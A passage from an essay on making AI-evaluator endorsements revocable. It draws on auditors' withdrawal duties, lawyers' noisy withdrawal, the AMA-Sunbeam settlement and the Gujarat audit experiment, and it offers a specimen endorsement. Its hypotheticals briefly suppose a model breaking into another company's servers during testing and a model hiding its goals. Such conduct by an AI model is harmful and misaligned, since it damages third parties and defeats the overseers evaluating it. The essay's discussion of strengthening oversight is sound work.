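3. If so, it advises the client to tell those people. The client can issue corrected accounts or, if the investigation will take a long time, announce that nobody should rely on the old ones.
4. It checks that the client has done this.
5. If the client refuses, the auditor informs every member of the client's board. It then tells the client, the regulators and anyone it knows to be relying on the report that the report no longer stands.

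The client gets the first chance to correct the record, but can't prevent a warning by refusing or by withholding evidence. If the client's refusal to cooperate prevents a proper investigation, the auditor can announce that it has received information the client hasn't helped to check, and that nobody should rely on the report if the information is true. The auditor may do this only if it believes the accounts are probably misleading. An AI evaluator could use similar wording when an employee describes a serious problem and the developer won't confirm it.

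Auditors must still investigate after they resign or the client dismisses them, under the PCAOB's *AI 22*, an official interpretation of the rule. A new version of a related PCAOB standard, *AS 2901*, takes effect on 15 December 2026. It covers auditors who discover that they never had enough evidence for their opinion, even if the accounts may be correct. They must obtain the evidence or take steps to stop people relying on the report. An AI evaluator that found a bug in its own test would be in the same position.

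AS 2905 doesn't require an auditor to keep looking for problems after signing, so AI evaluators that copied it would need to add a trigger for retesting. They would also have to publish any withdrawal notice themselves, because they would lack a regulator with clear powers to act on it.

### Departures that the public hears about

When a US listed company changes its auditor, it must tell the public within four business days under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, which companies use to report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The company must state whether the auditor resigned or the company dismissed it, and describe any serious disagreements they had during the last two financial years and since. It must then give the auditor a copy and file the auditor's letter stating whether it agrees with this account.

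The auditor's letter is valuable because a company that invents a harmless reason for the change risks being contradicted by the auditor, who knows what happened. Most filings report no disagreement, and an auditor who wants to leave quietly can agree with a bland statement. But readers at least learn that the auditor has left. A similar rule for AI would have prohibited the silent exits that METR offered companies in its industry pilot.

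Lawyers owe their clients more secrecy than auditors do, so the legal profession developed a way to warn people without explaining why. In 1992 the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised that lawyers must stop representing a client who is using their work to commit a continuing fraud, and that they may also disown that work. In this "noisy withdrawal", the lawyer ends the relationship and gives notice that people should no longer rely on the lawyer's earlier statements.

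When lawyers leave quietly, a client's fraud can continue. The law firm for OPM, a computer-leasing company, resigned in 1980 after learning that OPM had obtained loans with false documents. It didn't warn the firm that replaced it, and OPM obtained more loans by fraud.

An AI evaluator could make a noisy withdrawal in one sentence, such as "We no longer stand by our finding of 3 March about cyberattacks." This would reveal no trade secrets, but readers would infer that something was wrong, so the evaluator's contract would have to allow it. The main argument against such notices is that they discourage openness. When the SEC proposed in 2002 to require noisy withdrawals by some company lawyers, bar associations objected that clients would confide less in their lawyers, and the SEC never adopted the requirement. Developers might also tell an embedded evaluator less if anything they said could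 lead to a public notice. This loss seems smaller for evaluators than for lawyers, since a developer that hides serious problems from its evaluator isn't getting an honest review anyway.

### The cost of leaving Sunbeam

In 1997 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, discovered how expensive it can be to withdraw an endorsement without agreed terms for doing so. On 5 August it signed a five-year contract with Sunbeam, an appliance company, to put its name and logo on products including thermometers and blood-pressure monitors in return for a share of sales. Wolinsky (1997) reports in *Chainsaw vs. Sawbones* that the AMA had no plans to test the products.

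Doctors and newspapers attacked the deal as soon as the AMA announced it on 12 August. Nine days later the AMA asked Sunbeam to release it from the contract. It apologised publicly and offered to supply information leaflets without any endorsement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AMA Pulling the Plug on Deal With Sunbeam*. Sunbeam refused, and sued in September for more than $20 million. In CNN's *Sunbeam sues AMA* (1997), the chairman of the AMA's trustees says the board had neither reviewed nor approved the agreement. Wolinsky writes that board members had received a memo about the plan in June, though it left out the logo and the royalties.

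The AMA settled the following year for about $10 million, mostly for damages, as California Healthline's *AMA* reports. This was roughly 70% of the association's 1996 net earnings. Its executive vice-president was the fifth senior executive to resign over the affair, according to Clinica's *American Medical Association (AMA) executive resigns over product endorsement deal*. The AMA's delegates also banned endorsements of products the AMA doesn't make.

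If the contract allowed the AMA to leave early, doing so was still expensive. With a clause allowing either side to leave on 60 days' notice for a fixed payment, the AMA would have known what withdrawing would cost. Agreed wording for announcing a withdrawal might also have helped, because Sunbeam also complained that the AMA's explanation made the company look unworthy of the association.

The AMA left because of public criticism and wasn't hiding a fault in the products. But if it had stayed and later learned privately that a blood-pressure monitor gave false readings, it would have had to weigh warning patients against a lawsuit of this size, unless the fault itself released it from the contract. AI evaluators rarely sell their names like this, but advisers and public figures who sign promotional agreements with AI companies could face the same choice.

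### Auditors that the polluters didn't choose

Better wording won't help much if a developer can replace any evaluator that uses it. The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed how the audit market operated.

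Under the old system, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. This was less than it would usually have cost to take and analyse all the required samples, so some auditors were probably not taking them. The study covered 473 factories and put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report contained.
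- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory met the pollution standard. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same auditors reported more honestly under the new ones. This suggests the rules changed their behaviour rather than attracting more honest people. The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 of a standard deviation on average, and the dirtiest ones improved most.

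Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They think the changes support one another. Without the repeat visits, for example, a factory could still have bribed an auditor it hadn't chosen. They also have some non-randomised evidence that rewarding accuracy helped in the second year.

The experiment measured false reports rather than failures to correct old ones, so an auditor who had approved a factory the year before might still have hesitated to contradict that report. Gujarat also had advantages that AI evaluation lacks, including dozens of audit firms and a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. A chimney's emissions are also easier to check than whether a model is hiding its goals, which evaluators may reasonably disagree about.

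### Choosing and paying AI evaluators

In a similar system for AI, developers would pay into a fund and an independent body would assign the evaluators, who would keep their income whatever they reported. Brundage and colleagues suggest a minimum of $1 million for a more thorough kind of audit that lasts several months. If five developers each contributed $2 million a year, the fund could pay for up to ten of these audits annually.

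This would remove only part of A. METR already takes no money from developers, yet it still conceded some terms to keep a good relationship with them. A body that could guarantee access would help METR more than one that funded it. The body would also have to be independent. Developers could regain much of their influence by appointing its managers, and a government that wanted its own companies to succeed might also prefer lenient evaluators.

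Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into alternatives to payment by the audited company, with progress by the end of 2026. In the meantime, they suggest limiting how much an evaluator earns from any one client. Other professions often treat 10% or 15% of annual fees as the point where independence is in doubt. An evaluator that worked equally for five AI developers and nobody else would get 20% of its fees from each, exceeding both limits. It could get below them by taking on other kinds of work, but it would then be somewhat less specialised.

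Regular rotation lowers R instead, because a new evaluator has no earlier verdict to defend. The auditors who took over Arthur Andersen's clients benefited from this. But Gujarat's old system barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and false reports were still common. A new auditor still needs to please the factory that chose it. Rotation is also expensive in AI, where few evaluators have the necessary skills and each needs months to understand a developer's systems. Changing the lead reviewer within an evaluator every year or two would lose less knowledge, though the new reviewer might be reluctant to embarrass the old one.

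Random repeat checks might be the easiest part of the experiment to copy. If a second evaluator had a 20% chance of repeating each review, an evaluator that published ten reviews a year would have an 89% chance of being checked at least once. This would raise q, the chance that someone exposes a hidden problem, without relying on leaks from frightened employees. The developer would have to give the second evaluator access, so it would need to agree to the checks before it knew which reviews they would cover.

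### Legal protection and duties to report

Researchers who test AI models without a contract can lose their accounts or face legal action. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. Some policies banned tests that would reveal safety problems. The brief proposes a safe harbour, a guarantee that researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules won't be punished for it.

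A safe harbour would lower A for independent researchers, who could then check an endorsement after the endorser had moved on. It would help evaluators under contract less, because their main fear is that the developer won't invite them back. It should not excuse carelessness. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established practice, so that people harmed by bad audits can still claim compensation.

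Evaluators may also need protection when they correct themselves. In the earlier inspection company example, withdrawing a certificate had an expected cost of €4 million, compared with €2.5 million for silence. If a law prevented claimants from using the withdrawal notice as evidence of negligence, and this halved the chance of a lawsuit, the expected cost of withdrawing would fall to €2 million, less than the cost of silence. Fear of lawsuits can also end endorsements altogether. According to Wolinsky, the AMA introduced an earlier product seal in 1930 and dropped it in 1955 because it worried about injury claims.

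US law already gives company auditors both a duty to report and legal protection. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor that finds a serious illegal act must tell the company's board if managers fail to deal with it. If the board also fails to act, the auditor formally reports this to the board, which then has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board doesn't, the auditor must inform the SEC itself, even if it resigns. Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against the auditor for what it states in that report.

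A duty like this would raise L, because a silent evaluator would risk a penalty as well as its reputation. It would also give the evaluator an excuse for speaking up, since a developer can't easily accuse it of disloyalty for obeying the law. But the evaluator might then prefer not to find anything it would have to report, as a certifier in TÜV Rheinland's position might. A duty to report therefore works better alongside a duty to repeat certain tests.

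The table applies these changes to the endorser in the decision rule, whose B is 1. The numbers are again invented.

| Arrangement | R | A | L | Speaks if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed review with no exit terms | 4 | 5 | 16 | 0.50 |
| Expiry date, conditions and triggers | 1 | 5 | 16 | 0.31 |
| Independent body assigns the evaluator and guarantees access | 4 | 2 | 16 | 0.31 |
| Both of these changes | 1 | 2 | 16 | 0.13 |
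| Both, with a legal duty to report | 1 | 2 | 25 | 0.08 |

On these figures, either change alone would make the endorser more willing to speak than the researcher who had never endorsed the developer and whose threshold was 0.40. Evaluators can start with better terms for their endorsements, because that requires only a developer's agreement, while the other changes require an industry fund or a new law.

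### A specimen endorsement

An evaluator might put these terms together as follows, for an imaginary model:

> We tested Model X, version 2.1, from 1 to 26 February 2027 and judged there to be a low risk that it could carry out a major cyberattack without expert help. We have not assessed other risks, other versions or the developer as a whole. This finding expires on 31 August 2027. It is suspended automatically if the developer weakens the safeguards we tested, reduces our agreed access, or fails to tell us within five days about a security incident involving the model. If we receive evidence that could change our finding, we will publish a decision within 30 days. We may announce a suspension and its general reason without the developer's permission. The developer must quote our scope and expiry date with this finding, and we may correct broader claims.

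Suppose that on 10 April the model breaks into another company's servers during a test, and the developer tells nobody. An employee mentions it to the evaluator on 2 May. The five days for reporting have passed, so the evaluator can announce that it has suspended its finding because the developer didn't report an incident. It doesn't have to decide yet whether its verdict was wrong, which keeps R low. If it stays silent and someone finds out, people will see that it broke its own published promise.

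The wording still has weaknesses. The developer may deny that the event was a "security incident", so the contract should define the term. The evaluator also has to confirm the story without exposing the employee, and it may never hear of the incident.

Suppose the developer cuts off the evaluator's access to its logs in June, after an argument about a different report. The endorsement is then suspended, which makes the retaliation public and deprives the developer of the endorsement, so threatening to cut off access becomes less useful. But a patient developer can wait until 31 August and then decline to renew. The contract could close this gap by requiring both sides to explain publicly why the endorsement ended, as a listed company and its former auditor must.

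Finally, the developer may advertise that "independent experts found Model X safe". The evaluator can ask the developer to change the advertisement and publish a correction if it refuses. The evaluator shouldn't suspend its finding about cyberattacks for this reason alone, because the finding is still sound and suspending it would make the model seem less safe than the evaluator found. This is the easiest of the three events for the evaluator because it is defending its own work, as the academics did when Meta exaggerated theirs. The evaluator can't stop journalists from shortening the verdict, but it can point them to a sentence that limits the claim.

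Advisers and moral authorities can't list model versions, but they can adapt the same terms. An adviser could agree to serve for a year at a time and keep the right to publish a disagreement without resigning. A religious body could ask companies to renew their signatures on a statement of principles every two years and publish what they had done to follow it. A company that did nothing would drop off the list without anyone having to expel it.

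### Objections to revocable endorsements

Developers may refuse these terms. Most can still release a model without an evaluator's approval, and an endorsement that can be publicly withdrawn is less attractive to them than a permanent one. Evaluators would have more success if they all asked for the same terms, perhaps by adding them to AEF-1, because developers couldn't then choose the least demanding evaluator. Governments could also require revocable endorsements for the AI systems they buy. An evaluator working alone could start by asking for a stated scope, date and expiry, which wouldn't reveal trade secrets. If a developer refused even that, the evaluator could report the refusal in its review, or conclude that the developer mainly wanted to use its name.

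False alarms could be a bigger problem once the terms are in use. Suppose 100 models have endorsements and 5 of them have become dangerous. If the conditions fail for 90% of the dangerous models but also for 20% of the sound ones, about 24 endorsements will be suspended, 19 of them because of false alarms. Readers would start to ignore suspensions, and developers would press for looser conditions. Evaluators should therefore keep automatic suspension for a few serious failures, such as lost access, and let other events trigger only a review. They should also give the general reason for each suspension, so that readers can tell a missed deadline from a dangerous discovery.

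If endorsements have expiry dates, a validator that knows of a flaw can say nothing and wait for its endorsement to run out. Suppose 30 of 100 endorsements expire without renewal, 25 because nobody paid for another review and 5 because the validator knew of a problem. Readers can't tell which are which, as with the silent sellers in Dye's model. One answer is to require a closing statement in which the validator says whether it knows of anything that would have changed its finding. To keep hiding a flaw, the validator would then have to lie, which many people are much less willing to do than stay quiet. Expiry also shouldn't end the duty to correct a finding that people still rely on, just as resignation doesn't end it for an auditor.

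A sudden withdrawal might hurt people who depend on the model. A hospital that uses it to sort urgent cases can't replace it overnight, and switching in a hurry could be riskier than keeping a model with a known flaw for another week. An announcement could also draw attackers to a weakness that the developer hasn't repaired. The evaluator can limit this harm by giving the developer a fixed period to make repairs, narrowing the finding instead of cancelling it where possible, and warning the most exposed users first. Customers can help by avoiding contracts that end on the day an endorsement does. But if the model is already hurting people, the evaluator should publish at once, because until it does, users will keep trusting a finding that the evaluator no longer believes.
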